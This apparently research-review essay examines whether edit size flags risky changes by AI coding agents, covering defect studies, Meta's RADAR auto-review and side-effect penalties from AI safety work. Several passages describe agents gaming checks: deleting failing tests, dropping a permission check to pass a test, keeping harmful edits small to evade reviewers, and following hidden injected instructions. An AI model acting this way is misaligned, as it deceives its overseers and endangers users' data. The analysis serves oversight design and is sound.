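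Leaving out fixes by agents could produce ratios like these on its own. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that humans wrote only 27% of the verified fixes to agent pull requests, but 89% of those to human ones. Suppose agents made 20% of a project's commits and introduced bugs exactly as often as people. Counting only human fixes would then give a ratio of

$$\frac{0.27}{0.2 \times 0.27 + 0.8 \times 0.89} \approx 0.35$$

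The real bias may be smaller, because other studies find that humans do most of the later work on agent code. But the ratios aren't good evidence that agents introduce fewer bugs, and they don't separate large agent commits from small ones.

Khosravani and Mockus found that revert rates vary by agent. People reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, against 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. OpenHands's commits were reverted more often than human ones, at 1.38% against 1.03%. These averages don't show whether the size of a change predicts reverts, because an agent's overall revert rate can be low even if people revert its large edits far more often than its small ones.

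### Rework and survival

Researchers have also studied how soon people change or delete agent code. Quick rework might mean that the code was bad, and GitClear's reports have raised the worry that AI-written code is close to disposable. Pham and Ghaleb found some support for this worry, as later commits removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had introduced, compared with 4.1% for humans. The removed agent code had lasted a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for the removed human code. But the comparison pools different repositories and kinds of work. Pham and Ghaleb suggest that agents' code changes quickly partly because agents do more documentation and testing.

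Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, compared agent and human code within the same repositories. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until someone modified them or until the end of 2025. The hazard ratio, their main measure, compares how likely agent and human lines are to be modified at any given moment. It was 0.83 when every pull request counted equally, so agent lines tended to last longer. The difference was no longer significant when every line counted equally.

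By the end of the study, people had modified 38.0% of Devin's lines if each pull request counts equally, but only 23.6% if each line does. People therefore modified lines in Devin's large pull requests less often than lines in its small ones.

These rates don't show that large agent edits are safer. One pull request added 41.6% of all Devin's lines. If nobody modified any of those lines, the rate for the rest would be 23.6 / 58.4, or about 40%, and the advantage of large pull requests could come entirely from that one case. The rates are also per line, so a large edit can cause more rework even at a lower rate. A 150-line edit at 23.6% would have about 35 modified lines, while a 10-line edit at 38% would have about 4.

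Rahman and colleagues also tried to predict which files touched by agents would change again. Predictions based on a file's size and its number of changes in the previous three months ranked a file that later changed above one that didn't 78% of the time, compared with 70% for predictions based on the words in its code. Of the results here, this comes closest to repeating the churn research with agent code. However, the study counted any later change, and a file that people edit often will probably be edited again however good it is. About 80% of the files changed again, and by a rough keyword count only 36% of the commits that modified agent lines were bug fixes.

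Other researchers have reached different conclusions about how long agent code survives. Popescu and colleagues found that human code survives longer than code from any of the five agents they studied. Xia and Miller found no significant difference overall, but agent code had more bug-fixing changes. In a follow-up paper from November 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested how much such disagreements depend on the methods used. They ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying nine choices, including how to track a line when it moves, which files to leave out, and whether to compare code within or across repositories.

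For the agents that developers supervise closely, mostly Copilot, nearly every version of the analysis suggested that agent code lasts longer than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the analytic choices. Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and in each case changing a single choice changed the result.

One of those choices was whether to leave out third-party and automatically generated code. Such files held about 34% of the human lines but less than 4% of the agent lines. When every line was counted equally, including them raised the share of human lines that people modified from 30% to 50%, because projects replace these files in bulk. A study of change size would face the same problem. The largest edits often add generated files, so if those files stay in, large edits will appear to need a lot of rework even when nobody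 found anything wrong with them.

### The harms that defect data leave out

If larger agent edits do turn out to contain more bugs, flagging large edits will help a team that mainly worries about ordinary bugs, such as a wrong total on an invoice. Agents make such mistakes, and someone usually notices and fixes them, which is how they end up in the data.

Defect data are a weaker match for mistakes that nobody notices. The 14 performance fixes that changed a program's behaviour on untested inputs had all passed review. They would enter a defect dataset only after someone noticed the changed behaviour, reported it and fixed it. The data are also a poor guide to rare but serious harms, such as a leaked customer database, because most studies weight all defects equally and methods that predict bugs may not work for security flaws.

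Change size might work better for detecting a slower harm, code becoming harder to maintain. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite one study that found more redundant code in agents' work than in people's, and another that linked the use of agents to more complex code. Redundant code adds lines, so a line count should pick up some of it. Defect counts may miss this harm for years, because duplicated code can work correctly until someone updates one copy and forgets the other.

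The premise that larger changes are riskier fails most clearly when the harm is deliberate. An agent might remove a failing test to finish its task, or follow malicious instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file. The human data come from programmers who made honest mistakes and had no reason to keep them small. An agent trying to get something past a reviewer has a reason to keep the change small if it has learned that large edits attract attention, and it can do the harm in one line. Change size could correlate with accidental bugs as strongly for agents as for people and still be no help in catching deliberate harm.

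Some harms don't appear in a diff, because agents run commands as well as edit files. If an agent tests a three-line edit by running a clean-up script on the live database instead of a copy, it can delete every customer's records, and the diff will still be three lines long. To catch or prevent this, a team has to check which commands the agent ran and restrict what those commands can access.

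## What a flag catches and what it costs in review

A flag is worth using if the harm it prevents outweighs the reviewing time it takes. That depends on how common harmful edits are, how many of them the flag picks out, and how often reviewers find the problem when they look closely.

### The base rate

Meta gives every proposed change a Diff Risk Score, a machine-learned estimate of how likely the change is to cause a production incident (a failure in the live service). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents.

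Suppose agents submit 10,000 edits, of which 100 (1%) are harmful. The flag marks 1,000 edits, including 60 harmful ones, so it misses 40 harmful edits and marks 940 harmless ones. Its precision is 60/1,000, or 6%, so a reviewer opens about 17 flagged edits for each harmful one, compared with 100 when opening edits at random.

To see what happens at other base rates, assume that the flag always picks out the same share of harmful edits, $r = 60\%$, and the same share of harmless ones, $f = 940/9{,}900 \approx 9.5\%$. If $b$ is the base rate, then

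$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

| Base rate | Harmful edits in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | All flagged edits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 12 | 8 | 960 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 200 | 1,202 | 25% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,960 | 61% |

A flag that is right most of the time when 20% of changes are harmful will almost never be right when only 0.2% are. That base rate depends on what the team counts as harm. In the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, about 20% of changes introduced a defect. Outages are much rarer. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) report in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* that about two in a thousand diffs cause one. They also found that holding back the riskiest 10% of diffs caught over 40% of outages, well below the 60% in the illustration. At 40%,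 flagging 1,000 of 10,000 edits would catch 8 of the 20 that cause outages, or one for every 125 flags.

A correct flag prevents harm only if the reviewer then finds the fault. Suppose a closer review takes 30 minutes and finds half of the faults. Reviewing 1,000 flagged edits then takes 500 hours. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would stop 30 harmful edits, at about 17 hours each. With Meta's outage figures, they would stop 4, at 125 hours each. A serious outage at a large company can easily cost more than 125 hours of an engineer's time, so the flag could still be worthwhile there. For a bug that someone would notice and fix in an afternoon, even 17 hours is too much. A size flag also makes review slower because it picks out the edits that take longest to read. Ranking changes by risk did so badly under a fixed limit on reading time for the same reason.

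A team can also use the same score to decide what to skip. In the 1% example, the 9,000 unflagged edits include 40 harmful ones, a rate of 0.44%, which is less than half the average. A team that can't read everything might leave those edits to automated checks and spend its time on the flagged ones.

### How RADAR clears changes without a reader

Meta does this on a large scale, and it had a strong reason to try. Adams and colleagues report that over one year, significant lines per diff landed (merged) by a person rose by 106%. Diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. If both increases apply to the same work, each developer now lands about three times as many lines. Meanwhile, the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell.

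Meta's answer was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026. It reviews and lands some changes with no human reader. Many of them come from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which works from "runbooks". A runbook is a prewritten prompt for one kind of task, such as removing dead code or fixing broken tests. A change from a runbook has to get through five stages:

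1. **Eligibility rules.** Over the previous 60 days, the runbook must have caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed enough changes to give a meaningful record. It must also be under its daily cap. The change can't touch open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, or code that needs extra reviewers.
2. **Risk score.** The change's Diff Risk Score must be low enough compared with other changes.
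3. **Language-model review.** A language model reads the diff and looks for known kinds of safe change, such as formatting, added tests or refactoring that leaves behaviour alone. It also looks for risks, such as logic errors or ways around a login. The change passes only if everything in it is safe, the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10, and there are no signs of risk.
4. **Deterministic checks.** Automated checks with fixed rules, such as builds and tests, must give acceptable results.
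5. **Delay.** The approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails a check goes to a human reviewer. The risk-score threshold depends on where the change came from. At a threshold of P20, for example, only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores qualify.

| Source of the change | Usual threshold | Human review if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script that always makes the same transformation | none | none for each change, because people approved the script |
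| Runbook on an approved list | P50 | none |
| Other runbooks and AI tools | P20 | none |
| Person | P5 | after landing, or none if it also passes stricter checks |

Under the first row, a vetted script could make the 150-file rename from earlier without anyone reading the diff.

It may seem odd that RADAR is ten times as permissive with some agents as with people. But a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a record that Meta can check, while a person's diff could contain anything. An agent that takes on whatever task a developer types in is more like the person in this respect. P50 is therefore a poor precedent for general-purpose agents, and Meta itself uses P20 for AI sources that aren't on the approved list. (Divisions of the company can also set their own thresholds. One has relaxed the score for automated changes so far that it relies almost entirely on the language model.)

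### What one fiftieth means

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. The changes it reviewed had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the incident rate.

Neither ratio shows that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because Meta designed it to pick changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. Imagine that 5,000 clean-ups cause one incident and 5,000 changes to working features cause 50, regardless of who reviews them. If RADAR takes the clean-ups and people take the features, RADAR's incident rate is one fiftieth of theirs, even though it has prevented no incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't a causal estimate and that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random.

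The absolute incident rate is more informative than the ratio. If about two in a thousand of the other changes cause an incident, one fiftieth of that rate is 4 in 100,000. Human reviewers of those 100,000 changes could have prevented at most four incidents. At five minutes per change, the review would take over 8,000 hours, or more than 2,000 hours per incident. This is a good argument for leaving such changes to RADAR, regardless of how RADAR selected them.

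The true rate could be somewhat higher. Adams and colleagues calculate their rates over all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. Any of those that never landed couldn't have caused an incident, so the rate among landed changes could be up to 1.6 times as high. The count also leaves out regressions that someone fixed without declaring an incident, and anything people would have learned by reading the code.

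Adams and colleagues add in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means human reviewers would have missed every incident, reading the changes would have prevented none of them.

A proper comparison would randomly assign eligible changes to RADAR or to a person. Because incidents are so rare, the trial would need more than half a million changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the incident rate, assuming a rate of 4 in 100,000 under human review. RADAR has handled up to 25,000 changes a day, so Meta could run such a trial in a couple of months, but few other companies could.

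The published figures also don't show how permissive the score should be. Meta relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved about 60% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety didn't suffer, but they report one incident rate for the whole dataset, not separate rates before and after the switch. If the newly admitted changes were several times as risky as the earlier ones, the combined rate could still look low.

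### Can anyone check a large change?

Another reason to flag large edits, besides any greater risk of harm, is that people can't check them properly. If a reviewer approves 2,000 lines after skimming 200, the approval is little evidence that the other 1,800 are sound. A team that relies on human approval therefore has a reason to limit edits to a size that people can read, even if large edits are no riskier than small ones.

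This argument avoids one of the main doubts about applying the older research to agents. The reviewers are still human, so evidence about how people read code should carry over fairly well. It also applies to deliberate harm, because a long diff offers more places to hide something. (A short diff can still do harm, but a reviewer at least has a fair chance of reading all of it.)

A well-known rule of thumb, from a study at Cisco by the software company SmartBear, is to keep reviews under 200 lines. According to a passage quoted in *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, no review of more than 250 lines found more than 37 defects per 1,000 lines, while smaller reviews often found several times the average.

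The shared-denominator problem makes this evidence weaker than it looks. A reviewer who finds one defect in a 10-line change scores 100 defects per 1,000 lines. To score more than 37 per 1,000 on a change of just over 250 lines, a reviewer would have to find ten defects. Large changes also seem to contain fewer defects per line, so reviewers would find fewer per line even if they read every line equally well. It would be more useful to measure the share of a change's defects that reviewers find, but this requires knowing how many defects the change contained.

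Later research avoids the problem by measuring other things. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a 2015 study at Microsoft by Bosu and colleagues, which found that the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues with 106 participants, who were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file of a change than in the last and spent much less time on the later files. The experiment tested file order rather than change size, but it supports the idea that reviewers lose attention partway through a change.

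Rahman, Codabux and Roy also examined 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file with a 50% chance of getting a comment in a three-file change would have about a 29% chance in a thirteen-file change.

It is less clear whether those comments prevent bugs. Files that received more comments were no less likely to be involved in later bug fixes. The share of files involved in a later fix was lowest in pull requests of around ten files and higher in very small and very large ones. Even among files listed first, 57% were later involved in a bug fix. That rate is so high that the measure probably counts many bugs unrelated to the pull request, which makes it a poor test of whether reviewers missed something.

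### Review since agents arrived

The most detailed recent evidence on change size is a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company where AI tools were widely available, reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026). Some people skipped questions, so each percentage covers only those who answered. 47% said that at least half the time they had to review a change that was too large. 60% said this happened more often since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 13% said less often. Asked about doing a less thorough review than they wanted, 47% said this also happened more often, and 19% said less often.

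These answers show that reviewers feel overloaded by large changes, but not how many defects they miss. When Newman and colleagues asked about remedies, only 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks changes over a certain size or complexity, and 11% named it among the two most helpful strategies. If people only named strategies they had experience of, about six in ten of those who knew such a rule put it in their top two. The share was similar for the most popular strategy, having authors review their own work before submitting it (27% out of 41%). Teams that adopted a size rule may have been the ones that needed it most.

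*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code but get fewer human review comments per line. This suggests that people are scrutinizing the code less, though some of the decline could be because the code is cleaner or an AI reviewer has already made the obvious comments.

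*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that told its developers to double their output. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human approvals without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8 and reverts by only 1.4. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though the developers may also have noticed fewer faults because they read less of the code.

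The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton studied records from companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering work. The latest version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of an earlier version, reports that after firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more lines of code but didn't resolve significantly more of the tasks in their trackers. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per pull request, although pull requests were no larger than before.

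If change size stayed the same, it can't explain why reviewers sent back more work. Poorer first drafts are a more likely reason, and a size limit wouldn't improve them. The result also suggests that reviewers at these firms were still reading the code, since people who approve changes without reading them don't ask for corrections. But the data are observational, and some firms may have tightened their approval rules after outages, which would also lead to more requests for changes.

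Pull requests have grown elsewhere. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request among its customers rose 64%, from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. DX sells software for measuring developers' work, and its customers may differ from Jellyfish's. Meta's diffs also grew sharply. A team should therefore check whether its own changes have become longer before it adopts a size limit to speed up slow reviews.

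Even where size is the problem, a limit helps only if it leads to less code or makes the same code easier to understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct approach, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. The auditors would choose what to examine by its purpose and effect rather than its number of lines. Unlike a size limit, this would catch a team that had approved a hundred small changes without understanding what they did together. These audits would take far more time than counting lines, so auditors could examine only a sample.

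### Line counts, learned scores and models that read

A team that wants to flag risky edits can count lines, train a score on past incidents, or have a language model read each edit. Meta uses both a score and a language-model reviewer. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained risk models on changes that had caused severe faults and grouped the resulting controls into four levels, from no restriction to the strictest. Older versions of the score used logistic regression on measures such as the author's experience with the code. The version that Liu and colleagues describe gives the diff to a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta has trained on past changes. The model outputs 1 if the diff could cause an outage and 0 if not, and the score reflects how much weight the model gives to 1.

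Liu and colleagues report that language models were significantly more accurate than the regression. Nobody has published a direct comparison between Meta's score and a bare line count, but a rough one is possible. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, a defect-inducing change had more added lines than a clean one about 72% of the time. If harmful changes are rare, and the logarithm of lines added follows a bell curve of the same width for harmful and clean changes, flagging the largest 10% of changes would catch about a third of the harmful ones, compared with over 40% for Meta's score.

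The gap between the language model and the line count is smaller than one might expect, given how much more information the model has. However, the comparison probably makes the line count look better than it is. Zeng and colleagues used SZZ labels, which tend to mark large commits as the source of bugs, while Meta's labels come from real outages, which are harder to predict than ordinary bugs. At Prime Video, which also used labels from incidents, measures of code structure did far better than measures of volume.

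A model that reads the code helps most with edits whose size is misleading. A line count would always miss the one-line deletion of a permission check, but RADAR's reviewer checks specifically for ways around authentication and might catch it. The reviewer can also approve a large but trivial refactoring that a size rule would hold up. Adams and colleagues list no line cap among RADAR's eligibility rules, although the reviewer does treat high review effort and substantial structural changes as risks. The paper reports results only for RADAR as a whole, so how often the reviewer misses harmful edits is unknown.

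AI review in general has clear weaknesses. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of respondents said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian et al., 2026) cites a study in which AI help increased the number of minor issues reviewers found, but not the number of serious ones. People who used AI for review also reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are the most likely to turn to AI.

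An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. An agent that misunderstood the task when writing the code may well misunderstand it again during review. A misleading comment or description might also persuade a model that a harmful edit is harmless, though it can't change the number of lines.

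### What size still adds

A size flag is attractive mainly because it takes almost no work to set up. Git already provides the count, so a team can use the flag from the first day of a project, even with an agent that nobody has tried before. A learned score has to be trained on past incidents, and serious incidents are rare. If two in a thousand changes cause an outage, a team that makes 5,000 changes a year will have only about ten examples from that year to train on.

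A size flag is also easy to explain. Liu and colleagues report that Meta's engineers want to know why a diff counts as risky, and that they lose trust in warnings that give no reason. In Meta's review tool, the size warning shows that the diff has more substantial lines than 80% of others and recommends smaller changes, while the language model's warning shows only that the model predicts high risk from the diff's content.

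To show engineers where to look, Liu and colleagues highlighted the parts of the diff with the most influence inside the model, as measured by its attention weights. In tests on changes that had caused real outages, the two highest-ranked blocks covered the lines at fault about 54% of the time, while making up about 26% of the changed lines. For a single faulty line, that is about twice as good as highlighting the same share of lines at random. The highlighting doesn't explain what might be wrong with those lines.

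A line count is also easier to audit than a learned score. Years later, anyone with the repository can recompute it and check whether the team followed its own rule. To check a learned score, they would need the exact version of the model and any other data it used. Liu and colleagues expect continuous recalibration, so the same diff could get a different score a month later.

A fixed size threshold needs adjusting as changes grow. At DX's customers, a threshold of 72 lines would have flagged fewer than half of all pull requests in July 2025 and about half by June 2026. The extra flags take up reviewers' time even if the code is no worse. A percentile threshold such as P50 keeps the workload steady, but it can hide a general decline in quality. If all of an agent's work became riskier and Meta recalculated the percentiles from recent changes, the safest half would still get through. A team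 that uses percentiles therefore also has to track the absolute incident rate among the changes it lets through.

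## Edit size as a penalty on side effects

Developers can also subtract a penalty λS from the agent's reward during training, where S is the size of the edit and λ is a weight they choose. The penalty is meant to teach the agent to leave alone whatever the task doesn't require. AI safety researchers have studied similar penalties for about a decade, mostly with simulated robots, and many of the problems they found also apply to code.

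### Penalising change in general

A reward usually covers only the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they couldn't list everything else a robot might damage. The paper therefore discusses penalising change to the environment in general. A coding agent has the same problem if its reward depends only on passing tests, because nothing discourages it from breaking code that the tests don't cover.

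Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of these proposals. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designers specified, $b_t$ is a baseline state, and $d$ measures how far $s_t$ is from $b_t$. The designers have to choose a baseline, a distance and a weight. A penalty on diff size uses the starting repository as the baseline and the number of changed lines as the distance, so every changed line counts equally.

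### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began, but the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. The agent only had to walk to a goal square. With this baseline and two of the three distances tested, it learned to take the sushi off the belt on the way. The starting state can't be restored once the customer has eaten, so the agent reduced its penalty by preventing the meal.

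The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a version in 2017 in which nobody had ever switched the agent on. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But with this baseline, an agent can sometimes lower its penalty by undoing its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

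Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) avoided this in *Conservative Agency* with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once, when it moves the vase, and has no reason to put it back. However, Lindner and colleagues point out that undoing things is sometimes desirable. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind could then knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty for opening the door is the same whether or not the agent closes it afterwards.

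All three baselines have rough equivalents for code:

| Baseline | Known problem | Closest measure for code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent may block other people's changes | Diff against the version the agent first received |
| Inaction | Agent may undo its own results | Diff against the current main branch without the agent's work |
| Stepwise inaction | Agent gets no credit for cleaning up | Changed lines added up over every step |

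Suppose a colleague merges 500 lines while the agent is working. Under the first measure, the agent's diff grows by 500 lines if it accepts them, so it would score better by overwriting the colleague's work. The second measure avoids this. It can also avoid the vase problem if only the final version of the code earns the reward, because the agent would then lose the reward by undoing the fix.

The third measure, which sums the edits made at each step, discourages tidying up. If an agent adds 20 lines of debugging output and removes them before submitting, the final diff contains none of them, but the sum is 40. If the agent left them in, the sum would be only 20. A team that wants to penalise edit size should therefore compare the agent's final version with the current main branch. It is harder to choose the penalty's weight and how to measure the distance between the two versions.

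### Choosing the weight

Suppose a download page fails a test, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for making the test pass. The proper repair is the 150-line edit from the running example, but the test would also pass if the agent deleted the line that checks whether a user may download customer records.

| λ | Submit nothing | 150-line repair | Delete the permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
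| 0.001 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.99 |

The two edits score the same without a penalty, so any penalty makes the harmful one score higher. Once λ exceeds 1/150, or about 0.0067, the agent scores higher by submitting nothing than by making the proper repair, but deleting the check still scores higher than submitting nothing until λ reaches 1.

Even without such a shortcut, one value of λ can't suit every task. A feature that needs 2,000 lines is worth building only if λ is below 0.0005, and then the penalty for an unnecessary 50-line rewrite is less than 2.5% of the reward.

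Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from doing nothing to behaving unsafely. They cite Armstrong and Levinstein's observation that the range of useful values can be very small and hard to find safely. Turner and colleagues were more optimistic. In one of their simulations, they could apparently lower λ gradually until the agent became effective, without first making it harmful. But their distance measure penalized harmful actions much more than harmless ones. A line count penalizes the shortest edits least, so as λ falls, a dangerous one-line shortcut becomes worthwhile long before a careful repair does.

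Doing nothing isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where it would probably crash if it took no action. An empty diff has a size penalty of zero, even when it leaves open a security hole that attackers are already exploiting.

### What counts as distance

Amodei and colleagues warned that a penalty on side effects may depend heavily on how designers represent the world. A spinning fan, for instance, could count as unchanging or as constantly changing. Line counts have the same weakness, since re-indenting a file can change every line without altering what the program does.

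Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some waste is harmless, such as oxygen, and some is toxic. The system will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. No value of the penalty weight λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one risks toxic releases. Diff size has the same flaw, because it measures how much code changed and not what the change does.

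The penalty can also discourage side effects that people would welcome. If an agent fixing a bug notices a security hole in the next function, the lines it adds to repair the hole increase its penalty and earn no reward.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed a distance based on what the agent can no longer do. Let $P(x; s)$ be how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, where 1 means it is already there and 0 means it can never get there. Relative reachability is the average loss of access over all possible states $\mathcal{S}$, compared with the baseline:

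$$d_{RR}(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(P(b_t; s) - P(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could eventually reach all of them if it did nothing. If we ignore how long it takes to reach a state, relative reachability assigns a distance of 0.6 to an action that puts six states out of reach, and 0.1 to an action that puts one out of reach. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives both actions the maximum score. In one simulation, agents using the simpler measure took the shortest route and pushed a box into a corner, where nobody could get it out, while agents using relative reachability took a longer route and left the box movable.

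Turner and colleagues measured how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which they call attainable utility:

$$\text{Penalty}(s, a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s, a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect from goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Just five randomly generated extra goals were enough to prevent side effects. This seems to work because a destructive action usually interferes with many goals at once, so the designers don't need to know which ones matter.

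In Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, both measures avoided interference, harmful undoing and the trapped box when combined with the stepwise baseline. But these were tiny grid worlds, and they say that computing relative reachability exactly isn't practical in anything more complicated, because it compares every pair of states. A software system has far too many states for that. Still, the idea suggests which actions a penalty should target. A rename across 150 files may have a line count of 300, but Git can undo it, so it puts almost nothing out of reach. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, the line count is zero, and no later action can bring the records back.

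### Harms that a diff doesn't show

Suppose a test suite empties its database before each run. An agent changes one line of a configuration file, and the tests now connect to the live database instead of a copy. The next run deletes every customer's records. The diff size is 2 (one line deleted and one added), and someone can revert the edit in seconds, but reverting it restores only the database address. The team can recover the records only from a backup, and anything newer than the backup is lost.

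An agent can do the same damage with a single command, as in the earlier clean-up script example, and there may then be no diff to measure.

Leaked secrets are another case that a revert can't fix. If an agent commits a password to a public repository, deleting the line leaves the password in Git's history, and strangers may already have copied it. The team has to change the password, but there is no equivalent remedy if the agent published customers' medical records.

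Turner and colleagues similarly worried that designers might correct a bad reward only after a factory robot had broken expensive equipment. An agent's unmerged edit is much easier to undo, because deleting the branch removes it completely. A penalty on diff size therefore penalizes some of the most reversible things an agent does, but not the commands that can do permanent damage. Teams need to restrict what those commands can access, keep backups that the agent can't delete, and require a person to approve commands that erase or publish data.

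Merged code can also do irreversible harm later, when it runs. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with delayed effects by simulating what would happen if the agent took no further action. If the agent had just put a vase on a conveyor belt, the simulation would show the vase breaking a few steps later. A team can do something similar by running the changed program on a copy of its systems with realistic requests. This could reveal that strangers can now download customer records, but only if the test includes a stranger's request for them.

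### How much of an agent's edit is unnecessary?

A size penalty might still be useful for the narrower purpose of discouraging agents from changing more than the task requires. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) call this over-editing in *When Models Edit Too Much*. In one of their examples, a function needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

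The largest study of over-editing is Microsoft's *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026). It covers 7,660 patches by 18 models, all produced with GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real GitHub issues. The other 932 were for DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages. Every patch had passed its task's tests.

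Goel and colleagues split each patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They reverted one unit at a time and reran the task's tests, counting the unit as needed only if the tests failed without it. Suppose a date-reading function crashes on empty text, and the agent's patch has four units: the fix, a check on the type of input, a renamed variable and a leftover debugging message. The test fails only when the fix is reverted, so one unit in four is needed. The researchers graded developers' patches for the same tasks in the same way.

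The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as developers on SWE-bench Verified, but this ratio depends heavily on which lines count:

| Lines counted in the agent's patch | Ratio to developers (median model) |
|---|---|
| All lines | 2.33 |
| All lines outside test files | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

The first ratio is also somewhat unfair to agents, because it includes the tests they write but leaves out the developers' tests, which SWE-bench stores separately from the source changes.

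Goel and colleagues define extra edits as all test edits plus any other unit not needed to pass the tests. They count every test edit because SWE-bench replaces test files before grading, so its results can't show whether a test edit was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code and 26% were tests.

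The tests that agents added were often useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small artificial bugs in the agents' code for 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests. About 5% of the bugs were caught by the agents' tests but missed by the benchmark's.

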